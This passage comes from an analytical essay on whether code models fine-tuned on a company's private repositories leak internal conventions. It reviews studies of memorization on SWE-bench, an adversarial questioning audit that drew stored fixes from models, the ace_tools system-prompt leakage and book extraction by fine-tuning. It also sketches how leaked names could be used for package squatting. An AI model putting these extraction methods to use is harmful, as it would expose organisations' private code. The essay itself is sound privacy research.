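Steering could instead come from a coding tool's hidden instructions. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of Claude Code and Codex, cites Ong and Vikati as showing that recommended libraries change when a release brings a new model, but not when it changes only the tool. Ong and Vikati's February survey used a single version of Claude Code, so on its own it supports only the finding that recommendations change with the model.

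The wording of a request also affects which tool a model chooses, though less than the project does. Ong and Vikati phrased each request in five ways, and on average 76% of the phrasings led to the same top tool. Some of the variation was chance, because three runs of an identical request agreed completely only 73% of the time. In a later comparison of two Chinese models with Claude, Amplifying reports that the same questions produced different choices in English and in Chinese.

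### Tests that would separate the explanations

The cleanest test would use an open model whose developers have published its training data and intermediate versions. Researchers could count how often each library appears in the data, then give the same open-ended tasks to the base model, the finished model, and the finished model inside a coding tool. If the base model's choices already followed the counts, popularity would be the likely cause. A change between the base and finished models would point to instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and a change that appeared only inside the tool would point to the tool's instructions. The researchers would need to repeat each request many times and in several wordings. They would also need to run the code with the chosen library and with its alternatives to see whether the default was better.

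Even a close match with the counts would only be a correlation, since good libraries become popular. Showing cause requires changing the data and training again. *BiasBusters* (2025) does this to study how a model chooses between online services that do the same job. It continues the pretraining of Qwen3 8B on deliberately biased data. It measures the model's choice among language-identification services at the start and after each third of the data, with 500 runs each time. A version for private code would replace the biased data with an organisation's repositories and count private imports in unrelated tasks.

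Without such a test, we can't infer much about private defaults from the evidence on public ones. Suppose a million public files import PyTorch to train a classifier, and a lab's repositories add 2,000 files that import a private module instead. If every file counted equally, the model would give the private module a probability of about 0.2% and would never choose it under greedy decoding. Fine-tuning gives the private files more weight, but the surveys of public models don't show whether a few private repositories would then be enough to change a default that millions of public files established.

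## How a model learns one organisation's conventions

A few private repositories can affect a model more than their share of all code suggests, because a company can train on them last and on little else. Many companies want to do this because their code is full of internal conventions, which are an organisation's own default choices, such as a private module, a naming rule or a standard configuration. An ordinary model hasn't been trained on them, so employees have to spell them out in the prompt or correct the output by hand. A model fine-tuned on the company's code uses the private module without a reminder. The company wants this when an employee is working in the right repository, but the same line of code in an outsider's script would disclose a private name.

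### GitHub's custom models

In August 2024, GitHub opened a limited beta in which business customers could fine-tune Copilot on their own repositories, including their "proprietary libraries, specialized languages, and internal coding patterns" (GitHub, 2024). In a longer announcement, GitHub promised that Copilot would become familiar with a company's modules, functions and internal libraries, which could help new employees settle in faster. A new employee might therefore learn the name of a private module from a suggestion before opening the code that defines it.

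GitHub copied the chosen repositories to a training system, along with records of how the customer's developers had responded to earlier suggestions. It trained the model with LoRA and then deleted the copies. It put the conventions into the model's weights because looking up relevant files took too long for suggestions that appear while a developer types.

GitHub deployed a custom model only if it beat the standard one on a test that included held-out data from the customer's repositories. This favoured models that had picked up private conventions, because a model that had learned nothing specific to the customer would have had little chance of passing.

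In February 2024, GitHub said that it trained its models on an organisation's private repositories only if the organisation told it to (GitHub, 2024). It also promised never to use one customer's data for another customer's model, and it kept the models isolated from each other. These measures protect customers from each other, but the announcement doesn't describe any similar barrier between teams at the same customer.

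One early user was Microsoft, which owns GitHub. *Tailored Code Completions for C++ Developers* (Sweet, 2024) reports that GitHub fine-tuned a model on the private C and C++ code of Microsoft Office, and that Office developers found its completions more consistent with the product's macros (short names that expand into longer code), strict naming rules and feature gates (switches that turn features on or off). The post is promotional and gives no measurements, but it is a first-hand account.

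GitHub may since have withdrawn the feature. A copy of its documentation repository shows that GitHub deleted the page explaining how to create a custom model, though this doesn't prove that the service ended. In November 2025, GitHub (2025) began previewing a way for customers to connect Copilot to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other providers. GitHub now calls these connections "custom models", and they can include models that the customer has fine-tuned elsewhere. Companies can therefore still use a model fine-tuned on their code, but the provider or the company itself trains it and holds the weights.

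### Twenty projects and 320 models

Before Copilot's custom models, a Microsoft team tested how much a model could learn from a single project. *Exploring and Evaluating Personalized Models for Code Generation* (Zlotchevski, Drain and colleagues, 2022) begins by comparing the vocabulary of 930 public Java projects. With comments and Java keywords removed, the median project shared only 13% of its distinct words with another project. A model trained on public code has therefore seen few examples of most of the names in any one project.

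They then fine-tuned a model with 406 million parameters separately on each of 20 public projects. The model writes unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a function works. Each project had between 651 and 2,842 pairs of a function and its test. They used four training methods and four splits of each project's data, which made 320 models.

The average BLEU score rose from 0.16 for the untuned model to between 0.37 and 0.38 for the custom models, depending on the method. The untuned model almost never reproduced the developer's test exactly, while the custom models did so on the first attempt in about 4% to 6% of cases. When Zlotchevski and colleagues ignored names and compared only structure, the custom models matched the developer's test in about 13% to 14% of cases, compared with about 3% for the untuned model. The custom models also used names closer to those in the developers'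 tests.

Some of this improvement may come from near copies of training examples. A test file often contains a dozen tests that differ in one line, and the paper doesn't mention keeping tests from the same file on the same side of the split between training and test data. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can learn some of a project's conventions from a few thousand examples. The earlier estimate, in which a million public files outweigh 2,000 private ones, is therefore a poor predictor of what fine-tuning does. But every request contained a function from the project, which gave the model a strong cue about which conventions to follow.

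The method that needed the least storage left the original model unchanged and trained 10 million extra parameters, about 2.4% of the total. Its average BLEU score was almost the same as that of full fine-tuning. A project's conventions can evidently fit in a small add-on, as they did in GitHub's LoRA models. If the base model is public, a thief would need to steal only the add-on.

### One developer or the whole organisation

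The Microsoft experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning the project and how much from extra practice at writing Java tests. *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025) tested that directly by studying 100 developers at Apache, which hosts many open-source projects, and 36 at Spring, which makes widely used Java frameworks.

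The researchers tested the model on the 500 most recent examples from each developer's code additions. They removed the last 3 to 50 tokens of each addition, and the model had to restore them exactly from the rest of the method. All the fine-tuning data came from changes made before the test examples. One version of the model trained on the developer's own code, and another on code from all the studied developers in the organisation.

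Most of the experiments used a 60-million-parameter model that the researchers trained from scratch on public code from outside the organisation. Fine-tuning it on the organisation's code increased the number of exact completions for 93 of the 100 Apache developers and 35 of the 36 Spring developers. Fine-tuning on each developer's own code did so for 76 Apache and 30 Spring developers. The improvement was statistically significant for 64% of developers when the model was fine-tuned on the organisation's code, and for 30% when it was fine-tuned on their own.

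The organisation's model had also trained on far more code. Giagnorio and colleagues therefore trained two further models for the ten most active developers in each organisation. One used only as much of the organisation's code as the developer had written. The other used Java from unrelated projects, in the same quantity as the organisation's full set. The table shows the average rate of exact completion for those developers, calculated from the published results.

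| Further training | Apache | Spring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 21.8% |
| Developer's own code | 38.2% | 23.4% |
| Organisation's code, same amount as the developer's | 35.8% | 22.5% |
| Organisation's code, full amount | 41.7% | 24.8% |
| Unrelated Java, same amount as the organisation's | 36.0% | 21.9% |

The model trained on the organisation's code performed better because it had more training data. When the amounts of data were equal, the developer's own code helped more than the organisation's.

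The model in the last row serves as a reference model because it had the same amount of further training, but on unrelated Java. At Spring, unrelated Java added almost nothing, so nearly all of the 3-point gain came from Spring's own code. At Apache, unrelated Java accounted for 4.2 of the 9.9 points. The remaining 5.7 points are an estimate of what the model learned specifically from Apache's code, although one developer accounts for about two fifths of them. For that developer, the rate was 28.8% with no further training, 46.4% after training on unrelated Java and 70.0% after training on Apache's code.

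Developers with unusually large gains had written a lot of project-specific boilerplate, such as methods that compare two objects or print one as text. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to complete a method called getLongnvarcharColumn. The model tuned on the developer's earlier code correctly called readProperty, which the project uses for this purpose elsewhere, while the untuned model suggested something else. This is like the private import in the invented case, but smaller and in public code, since someone who knew Java well still wouldn't know to call readProperty. However, the prompt contained a method name from the same project.

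New vocabulary doesn't obviously explain the gains. For the median Apache developer, the organisation's training data contained 58% of the names and fixed values in the test set, compared with 53% for the generic data. The difference was larger for method signatures, with 17.5% of those in the test set also appearing in the organisation's data and 11.9% in the generic data. Some of the matches in the organisation's data were probably earlier versions of the same method, because the data came from successive edits to the same projects. The model may therefore have learned partly from old drafts of the code it had to complete, which would also happen with a company's repositories.

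Giagnorio and colleagues repeated the test with Code Llama, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta that had probably already been trained on both organisations' public code. They compared a copy fine-tuned with LoRA on the organisation's code with a baseline copy trained briefly on unrelated projects to learn the task format. The average rate for the same 20 developers was 57.9% after fine-tuning, against 53.9% for the baseline, at Apache, and 42.7% against 39.0% at Spring. Pretraining had not taught Code Llama everything about the code that fine-tuning could. Unlike the earlier test, this one did not include a comparison with an equal amount of unrelated Java, so extra training may account for some of the gain of about 4 points.

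### Semantic scopes, step by step

Unlike Apache and Spring, which are public, the two codebases IBM Research worked with in *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* were proprietary. The paper calls them DataB, a database system with 13 million lines of C and C++, and STM, a platform for managing assets and facilities with 1.3 million lines of Java. Developers told the team they wanted to press a key, rather than write a prompt, and have the model finish the current piece of code in the right style and then stop.

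That piece of code is a semantic scope, meaning a stretch of code that belongs together in meaning, such as the body of a loop or the arguments of a function call. In Java and C++, a scope usually coincides with whatever lies between two matching brackets, so software can find scopes without human labelling. The method has six steps:

1. Collect the repository's files, sort them by language, and record details such as each file's path and date.
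2. Find the candidate scopes. They nest, so one function body can contain several smaller scopes.
3. Keep scopes of 50 to 1,000 bytes with at least 200 bytes of code before them. The team could also filter by date or exclude code that uses outdated names.
4. Split the code into a query, which is up to 3 kilobytes of code leading up to the scope, and a label, which is the scope itself. Put an end-of-text token after the label so that the model learns where to stop.
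5. Add pairs whose label starts partway through the scope, because a developer's cursor won't always be at the beginning.
6. Fine-tune the model to predict the label from the query.

Suppose the lab's repository contains this line:

```
start_run(cluster="heron-west", nodes=96, checkpoint_dir="/heron/nightly")
```

The query ends at the opening bracket, and the label is everything after it. If q is the query and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the label, training pushes up

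P(y₁ | q) · P(y₂ | q, y₁) · … · P(yₘ | q, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

This is the product from ordinary training, without the factors for the query. The model reads the query but isn't trained to write it.

That detail matters for the invented case because import lines would rarely become labels. They stand near the top of a file, outside any brackets and often with little code before them. A model tuned this way might correctly complete a call to a private function but have had almost no training in importing the module that contains it. Fine-tuning on whole files avoids this gap because the model trains on every line. This is an inference from the method, and the paper does not test which lines a model writes in a new file.

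### The right form with the wrong severity level

The surrounding code determines some function arguments, but others are discretionary, meaning that several values would be valid and the programmer chooses one. For example, a programmer who logs an error chooses its severity level.

The paper's main example is a logging call in one of the proprietary codebases. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B all of the file before the call and a prompt written for the task. The model got three required arguments and one optional argument right but left out the markers that the codebase places around optional arguments. The fine-tuned model, IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite, had no prompt but supplied usable values for every required argument and included three of the four optional arguments, with the markers.

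The model also got the severity level wrong, writing PD_LEVEL_ERR where the original call used PD_LEVEL_SEV. Both names follow the house naming pattern. The team concludes that models can't reliably predict such choices unless the prompt specifies them.

An outsider who saw this output would learn that the company has a logging function with severity levels and what some of its arguments look like, but not which events the company considers severe. In a training setup, a cluster name that appears in every launch call would be part of the convention, while a learning rate that changes from run to run would be discretionary.

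The team tested the models on 173 completions from DataB and 156 from STM. They built the tests by hand with the codebases' developers, using only files kept entirely out of training. When they allowed parts of the same file into training, the scores overstated how well the models worked for developers on new code. They also searched the training data to make sure it didn't contain the correct answers. A good score therefore can't come from copying the exact answer, so it is better evidence that the model learned a convention.

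The score is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Changing ERR to SEV takes three edits. The table gives Granite's average distance from the correct code before and after fine-tuning. Each measurement uses only the opening part of the output that best matches the correct code. Lower numbers are better.

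| Code to complete | DataB | STM |
|---|---|---|
| Logging call | 347 → 129 | 40 → 29 |
| Function call | 84 → 42 | 40 → 21 |
| Function body | 404 → 321 | 343 → 224 |
| Loop body | 284 → 238 | 142 → 153 |
| Body of an "if" | 188 → 229 | 132 → 144 |
| Body of an "else" | 186 → 189 | 60 → 78 |

Fine-tuning roughly halved the distance for function calls in both codebases and reduced it by almost two thirds for DataB's logging calls. Granite got slightly to moderately worse at the bodies of "if" and "else" statements. Logging calls follow a template, while the code inside an "if" depends on the program's purpose, so these results suggest that the model learned the codebase's forms more than its logic. But most of the results are based on fewer than 40 test cases per codebase, and Llama 3.1 8B, the other model the team tuned, improved more consistently.

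Granite's distance for DataB function calls fell from 9,834 to 45 when measured over the whole output, including everything after the useful part. Most of that drop came from the model learning to stop there, which helps developers but has little to do with private conventions.

One developer said that the custom model was not tailored to their work outside DataB but did "surprisingly well" on it, and better than the untuned version. Their situation was similar to that of the engineer with the email classifier, since both used a model trained on private code for something else. In the comment, the developer doesn't say whether DataB's names or macros appeared in the other code, and the team measured only completions inside the two codebases.

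### Who trains on their own code

The Office model adds to the evidence from Google, GitHub and Meta that large technology companies train models on their own code.

These cases differ in who can use the resulting model. Google's internal Gemini and the Office model served the companies' own developers, who mostly had a right to see their company's conventions, while GitHub's Copilot model reached the public. Meta's corrections may also influence a model that outsiders can use, although corrections to individual answers contain much less of a codebase than its repositories do.

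None of this shows whether OpenAI or Anthropic trains models on its own work. Engineers at both companies use their own models every day, and those sessions would make useful training data because they show where a model failed and what an expert wanted instead. That is a reason to suspect the practice but not evidence of it, so the first of the four premises still needs separate proof for each company.

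### When a model wrote the repository

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This doesn't show that Anthropic trains Claude on that code. But if a lab trains on a repository that its model largely wrote, a habit that looks like a convention of the organisation may have started as the model's default.

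Suppose an outsider notices that a lab's model nearly always puts the settings for a training script in a class called RunSettings, and rightly guesses that the lab's repositories do the same. The model could have learned the name from the lab's engineers, or it could have already tended to use the name and introduced it into the repositories. In the second case, the outsider has learned about a tendency that any customer could observe in the model, but very little about how the engineers choose to work.

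Private names, such as that of the heron-west cluster, are harder to explain as defaults, because a model that has never seen such a name is very unlikely to produce it. If the name appears in the model's output, it almost certainly came from the lab's files or from the prompt, whether a person or a model wrote it there.

Model-written code could make such names easier to extract. Zhu and colleagues found that coding agents almost always follow a project's existing files when those files are consistent. An agent working in the lab's repositories would therefore import the private module wherever the surrounding code does. If agents also produce more code than people did, the repositories will contain more copies of the same import, and repetition is the factor that most clearly raises the rate of reproduction. No one appears to have measured this effect.

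The repository's history would help show whether the engineers or the model introduced a name like RunSettings. If engineers used the name before the model wrote much of the code, it is more likely to be theirs. For Anthropic, by its own figures, that would mean code from before February 2025. Most of the code in a repository may still be that old, because the 80% figure covers only what Anthropic merged in one month.

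The control that Giagnorio and colleagues used suggests a more direct test. A lab could fine-tune one copy of a model on its own repositories and another on an equal amount of code that the same model had written for unrelated public projects. A habit that became stronger only in the first copy would be a better candidate for a lab convention, since one that became stronger in both would probably be the model's own.

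## Whether ordinary tasks bring private code out

Most extraction experiments give the model at least one of three things: opening lines to continue, a function name, or a sign that a private codebase exists. The engineer who wants an email classifier gives it none of them. The third premise, that ordinary tasks bring private code out, therefore depends on how much a prompt can leave out before the model stops reproducing what it learned.

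### Four kinds of prompt

The table ranks four prompts by how much they give away, with the lab's invented warm-up function as the target.

| Prompt | Example | Who could write it |
|---|---|---|
| True prefix | The code just before the function, plus its first two lines | Someone who already has the file |
| Function signature | `def warmup_lr(step):` | Someone who knows the name or happens to choose it |
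| Description | "Write a function that raises the learning rate steadily, then holds it" | Anyone who knows the technique |
| Unrelated request | "Write a script that sorts my customer emails" | Anyone |

The prompts lower in the table are weaker because more public code fits them. A true prefix usually fits one file and its copies. The description fits every public version of the same technique, so the model could produce any other warm-up length in the training data instead of the lab's 3,000 steps.

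Even a short prompt can be a strong cue for private code if it is distinctive. The signature "def main():" appears in too many programs to identify any one of them, while a vague description that mentions heron-west points to a single lab.

The rates measured with prefixes and signatures don't apply to the other two prompts. They also come from different models and code and use different criteria for a match, so comparing them wouldn't show how much difference a prefix makes.

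The best evidence on whether models reproduce actually private code when prompted with a description of it is still the hardware study by Wang and colleagues, whose prompts named each module and its ports. Studies of public code have removed more cues from their prompts.

### Naming the right file from a bug report

Much of that work uses SWE-bench, a benchmark built from GitHub issues (bug reports and requests) in 12 open-source Python projects. A model normally gets the issue and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked by hand.

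In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the project's name and the text of the issue, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the real fix. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 76% of its answers correct on SWE-bench Verified.

Some issues contain the answer because people paste file paths and import lines into bug reports. The researchers therefore scored the remaining issues separately, and the table shows those fairer results.

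| Source of the issues | o3 | Range for all ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 50–70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63% | 50–65% |
| More recent issues, same projects | 50% | 31–50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 47% | 31–47% |
| C# projects | 18% | 6–25% |

Liang and colleagues attribute the higher scores on SWE-bench to memorization. The 7-point gap between o3's first two results could also come from task selection, because the engineers who chose the Verified tasks removed badly described ones, and a clear report makes the file easier to name. Neither the other SWE-bench tasks nor the more recent issues in the same projects went through that selection, so it can't explain the 13-point gap between them. That gap is more likely due to some memory of particular issues and their fixes.

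For private code, the 47% matters more than the 70%. The other popular projects include pandas, NumPy and PyTorch, which are almost certainly in the models' training data too, so the 47% is not a baseline for models that know nothing about the code. When o3 named the right file in nearly half of those cases, it was using some knowledge of how the projects are laid out, and perhaps also guessing from the issue's wording, since an issue about ridge regression probably concerns a file with "ridge" in its name.

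The C# results suggest that such knowledge may drop off quickly outside the most famous projects. No model scored above 25% on the C# issues, even though the projects had about as many files as the SWE-bench ones and the issues were slightly longer. This is weak evidence at best, because only 64 C# issues remained after filtering and folder naming conventions differ between languages.

An issue also gives the model details specific to the project, including its name and its terms for classes and options. An outsider couldn't write such an issue about a private repository, but an employee without access to the code could perhaps do so by copying from an internal error message.

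In a harder test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked eight of the models to rewrite them. The prompt contained the issue, the rest of the file, and the names of the missing functions. They measured overlap as the share of five-token runs in a model's code that also appear in the real code. Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, with 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on more recent issues from the same projects, and 13.9% on the other popular Python projects. About half of the 34.9% could therefore be overlap that occurs whenever two pieces of code are written for the same purpose.

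Models may have copied some of the rest from the prompt rather than recalled it from training. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 SWE-bench patches, in which Aleithan and colleagues found that the issue text contained the complete solution in 32.67% of cases.

The same eight models also received true prefixes, here the lines just before each passage the fix changed. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks. A changed passage can be a single line. The researchers report this test only for SWE-bench Verified, so there is no baseline rate for unseen code to subtract from these figures.

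### Known fixes from a task number

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a more aggressive test. GPT-5 questioned three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. It was given the task number, the issue, the real fix and the tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw out details. One judge model rated how much new information each answer contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Staff then manually reviewed the strong cases that OpenAI published.

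All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the issue for some tasks:

- Gemini received only a task number and a demand for the exact text. It returned the corrected pattern for valid usernames in Django, a popular web framework, with the right line numbers.
- Claude received a task number and a short description of an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and the method, and quoted a code comment and the four lines below it that the fix had removed.
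- GPT-5.2 received a task number and part of a sentence from a Django issue about logging in without a username. It named the class and the method, and wrote the condition that the fix had added.

The published text of the last answer differs from the real fix, although OpenAI describes it as exact. GPT-5.2 put the new check a few lines too early, before Django looks for a login name stored under another label, such as an email address, so its version could reject valid logins. The model recalled the wording of the change better than its position, and someone without the real file would have no way to notice the error.

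The audit shows that these models have stored some fixes, but it doesn't measure how often they would produce them. OpenAI published no overall rate, and the prompts were very different from ordinary requests. The questioner already knew the answer, asked openly for memorized text, and supplied task numbers that work like labels for particular pieces of training data.

One case in the audit did come from ordinary work. GPT-5.2 was adding a feature to Django, and the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. Without being asked to recall anything, the model wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". This is the closest public example of a model bringing an unmentioned name into a normal programming task, although it was working on Django itself. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved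 even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the others depended on recall.

### Recall without being asked

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports overall rates, which OpenAI's audit lacks, for four other models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini. Human experts showed each model a task number and a small part of the issue, then gradually revealed more and recorded any correct details the model gave that were not yet in the prompt. Every model recalled something specific in more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and part of the actual fix or its tests in more than 18%. The 65% includes correct file names, which a model can sometimes guess, and the description of this test mentions no comparison with tasks too new for the models to have seen.

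The paper's main experiment is better controlled and closer to everyday use. Coding agents received a bug report and a working copy of the project, as they would in a normal job, but Chen and colleagues had disguised both. They reworded the report, renamed the project's files, classes and functions (Django's QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite), reordered the definitions within each file, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing its behavior. The agents still had everything they needed to find and fix the bug.

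Success on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and renaming alone lowered it more than any other single change. More than 80% of the extra steps the agents took went into exploring the project. Odd names could make any codebase harder to work in, so the researchers made the same changes to tasks created after the models' release. Success there did not fall, although the agents still took more steps. This suggests that the agents solved fewer of the older tasks because the changes kept them from using what they remembered.

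This is the best evidence here that models use stored knowledge of a codebase during ordinary work. The advantage shrank without the familiar names, which suggests that those names help trigger the knowledge. The email classifier request contains none of the lab's names. If private code behaves the same way, an outsider's first request would rarely bring it out, but one private name in the output could make others more likely, since each new token depends on the text so far.

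### Famous projects and private ones

None of these percentages should carry over to a lab's repositories, because the SWE-bench projects are among the most copied code in the world. Their fixes also appear in later versions, release notes and discussions, and the benchmark is public. A lab's launch script, by contrast, might exist in one repository, with a few variants. When OpenAI ran its questioning procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark designed to be harder to contaminate, it found far fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

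Fine-tuning partly makes up for this, because it gives private files more weight. The studies of public projects can't show which effect is stronger.

A result from fiction also weakens the assumption that extraction needs a piece of the original. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. Prompted only with summaries, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data. That figure combines 100 attempts per passage and counts matches as short as five words, but single copied stretches ran to more than 460 words, so a description can be enough to retrieve stored text.

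### A private module in users' scripts

ChatGPT users have already encountered something very like the invented private import. In 2024 they began to find a module called ace_tools in the Python code ChatGPT wrote. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *ChatGPT recommends the use of the Open AI internal library ace_tools*, people describe getting it after asking for code to scrape company data from the web, to compare two datasets and to make a table of a wizard's skills for a game. The last line of the code imports ace_tools and calls its function display_dataframe_to_user, which shows a table on screen but did not exist on the users' own machines.

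These posts are unverified, but so many people quote the same line that there is little reason to doubt it appeared. Some users were looking at code that had run correctly in ChatGPT's own Python sandbox, where the module works. The line was a mistake only in scripts meant for someone else's computer.

The name probably came from the prompt. In the same thread, one poster quotes the hidden instructions for ChatGPT's Python tool, which tell the model to display tables with ace_tools. If the copy is genuine, the name was in the model's context whenever the tool was switched on, even if the user had never seen it. The simplest explanation is then context leakage, in which the model applied an instruction about its own sandbox to code it wrote for the user.

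But no trustworthy source confirms where the name ace_tools came from, and nobody in the thread identifies themselves as OpenAI staff. The poster recommends switching off the code tool in ChatGPT's settings, which should remove the instructions, but no one reports repeating the same requests with it off. OpenAI may also have trained the model on examples of the tool in use, in which case the name could come from both the weights and the instructions. ChatGPT told several users that ace_tools was a custom part of its platform, but it could have inferred that from the instructions, so its answer doesn't show whether the name came from them or from training.

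A fair test would make the same requests with a prompt that doesn't mention ace_tools. In *Huge escalation in input tokens when using code_interpreter*, a user posted what appear to be the Python tool's instructions for the model when it is used through OpenAI's API, and these describe a similar sandbox without mentioning ace_tools. If the model still imported ace_tools under those instructions, the name would have to come from its weights.

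Even then, the model would need to have been trained before the name became public. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now has a page for *ace_tools_open*, a working substitute for the module. A newer model could have learned the name from that page or from the complaints.

Two other forum reports look more like learned reproduction. In *Assistant API invoking "code_interpreter" tool when it shouldn't*, a developer describes an assistant that sometimes called a code-running tool it had not been given. In *Receiving an unknown tool "browser"*, a model tried to use a browsing tool that the developer didn't recognise, and a reply blamed training for the chat product, which it said was "bleeding over" into the API. That explanation is plausible but untested. OpenAI seems to add its own text to some API prompts, so a developer can't always be sure what text the model received.

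If ace_tools came from the prompt, OpenAI could stop the leak by rewriting a few lines of it. But if a lab found heron-west in customers' scripts and no prompt mentioned it, the lab would have to change the model or filter its output.

### Three requests to a lab's model

Suppose a lab fine-tunes a model on its own repositories and does no further training. An outsider then makes three requests: sort a list, train a small classifier, and launch a training run across several machines. The following analysis is based on reasoning, not measurement.

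The model's training data contain both public code and the lab's code, and the request affects which of the two the answer will resemble. Let h be the probability that the model continues as if it were writing the lab's own code, and let a be the share of the lab's code for that kind of task that contains a private name. If public code never contains such names, the chance that one appears in the answer is

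P(private name) = h · a.

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the two factors combine.

| Request | h | a | Chance of a private name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Train a small classifier | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Launch a multi-machine run | 30% | 90% | 27% |

Asking a model to sort a list in Python should reveal almost nothing about the lab's private code. Python has a built-in function for sorting, which the lab's engineers use like everyone else, and the model's training data includes a vast number of public files that use it. The answer might follow the lab's style for comments or type annotations, but many companies share that style.

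The result of the classifier request is harder to predict. Public tutorials cover the task thoroughly, which keeps h low, but the task is closer to the lab's main work than sorting is. The most likely result is a script that uses a public library, perhaps organized like the lab's own scripts, with the options in a class called RunSettings. A private import is possible but less likely. If its chance is 2% per attempt, greedy decoding would almost never produce it, but under random sampling the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

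The multi-machine run should reveal the most because the request leaves so many details unspecified. The script needs a cluster, a number of chips per machine, a place to save checkpoints and a rule for what to do when a machine fails. There are fewer public examples, and their values vary between organisations, while the lab's scripts use consistent values. The model could fill in the lab's values with a call such as start_run(cluster="heron-west", nodes=96). The arguments in that call are data carriers, which models tend to reproduce more readily than logic.

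The same request also offers the easiest protection, because a real customer would often say which cluster software they use and how many machines they have. These details fill some of the gaps and make it clear that the cluster is not the lab's. A well-trained model might also write obvious placeholders or ask for the missing details. The riskiest request is a short one without such details, such as "write a launch script for a large training run".

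### Whether later training would hide the habits

After training a model on private files, a lab that sells it would normally go on to general instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks unrelated to the lab's own code. This could lower h for all three requests by teaching the model to write for people outside the lab, with public libraries and code that runs anywhere.

The evidence from books supports this for customers. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same kind of plot summaries before any fine-tuning on novels, and it never copied more than 26 words in a row. The effect is easier to see with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released versions from before and after instruction tuning. By the same generous measure, the version from before instruction tuning reproduced up to 92% of a book, and the instruction-tuned version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%.

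Instruction tuning had hidden the text without removing it. When the researchers fine-tuned the second version on Haruki Murakami's novels, coverage of books by other authors rose again, to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Salerno and colleagues' results for StarCoder2's older code fit this pattern. Later training therefore protects a lab better against customers who can only send prompts than against anyone who can fine-tune the model.

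But copying can drop without a similar drop in house habits. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, fine-tuned on authors' complete works, repeated little of their text word for word. Liu and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that such models write convincingly in an author's distinctive style. An internal convention is more like a style than a passage, so a lab could find almost no copied files in its model's output and still sell a model that arranges every training script the way the lab's engineers do.

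Clear instructions should help as well. When Zhu and colleagues gave coding agents project files that conflicted with the agents' defaults, the agents nearly always followed the files, and a user who asks for scikit-learn by name will presumably get it. Instructions don't always override strong memories. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested models on well-known school problems with slightly changed conditions, and scores dropped by more than half in some cases because models gave the familiar answers. Adding instructions or worked examples did not fix this. But those problems are far better known than any lab's import line, so a private habit should be easier to override.

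For the email classifier, later training would probably keep the model from reproducing private code. Public code offers a good answer, and a script with a private import fails as soon as someone runs it, so any training that rewards working code would discourage the import. It wouldn't discourage a house style that runs correctly. The protection is less certain for the multi-machine launch script, since few training environments can run one. It also depends on the order of training. If a company fine-tunes an in-house assistant on its repositories as the last step, no later training suppresses what the model learned from them, and the assistant's everyday users include employees who can't open some of those repositories.

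## What an outsider could infer about a lab from the code

The fourth premise is that an outsider who sees a private detail can learn something useful from it about the lab's infrastructure or training setup. This depends on whether the outsider has reason to believe the detail is real and whether it is worth knowing. The details that are easiest to believe are often the least useful. For example, an odd private name almost certainly came from the lab, but an outsider can learn little about training from it. An unpublished learning rate could be valuable, but it is harder to recognize as real because it looks like any other number.

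### What each kind of detail shows

The table sorts details that a training script might contain by what they show. All the examples are invented.

| Detail | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Private module name | `import heron_train` | Identifies a tool |
| Evaluation name | `eval_suite="repo_repair_v3"` | Identifies a tool and hints at the lab's goals |
| Cluster and storage layout | `cluster="heron-west"` | Describes a system |
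| Launch flags | `--spare-nodes=4` | Describes a system |
| Parallelism settings | `tensor_parallel=8, pipeline_stages=12` | Describes a system and may convey part of a method |
| Optimizer and schedule values | `peak_lr=2.2e-4, warmup_steps=3000` | Conveys a method if the values are new and work well |
| Data-mixing code | A function that raises the share of code late in training | Conveys a method |

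An attacker could use a tool's name even though it doesn't reveal how the tool works. For example, they could publish a malicious package under that name on a public index and hope that one of the lab's machines installs it by mistake.

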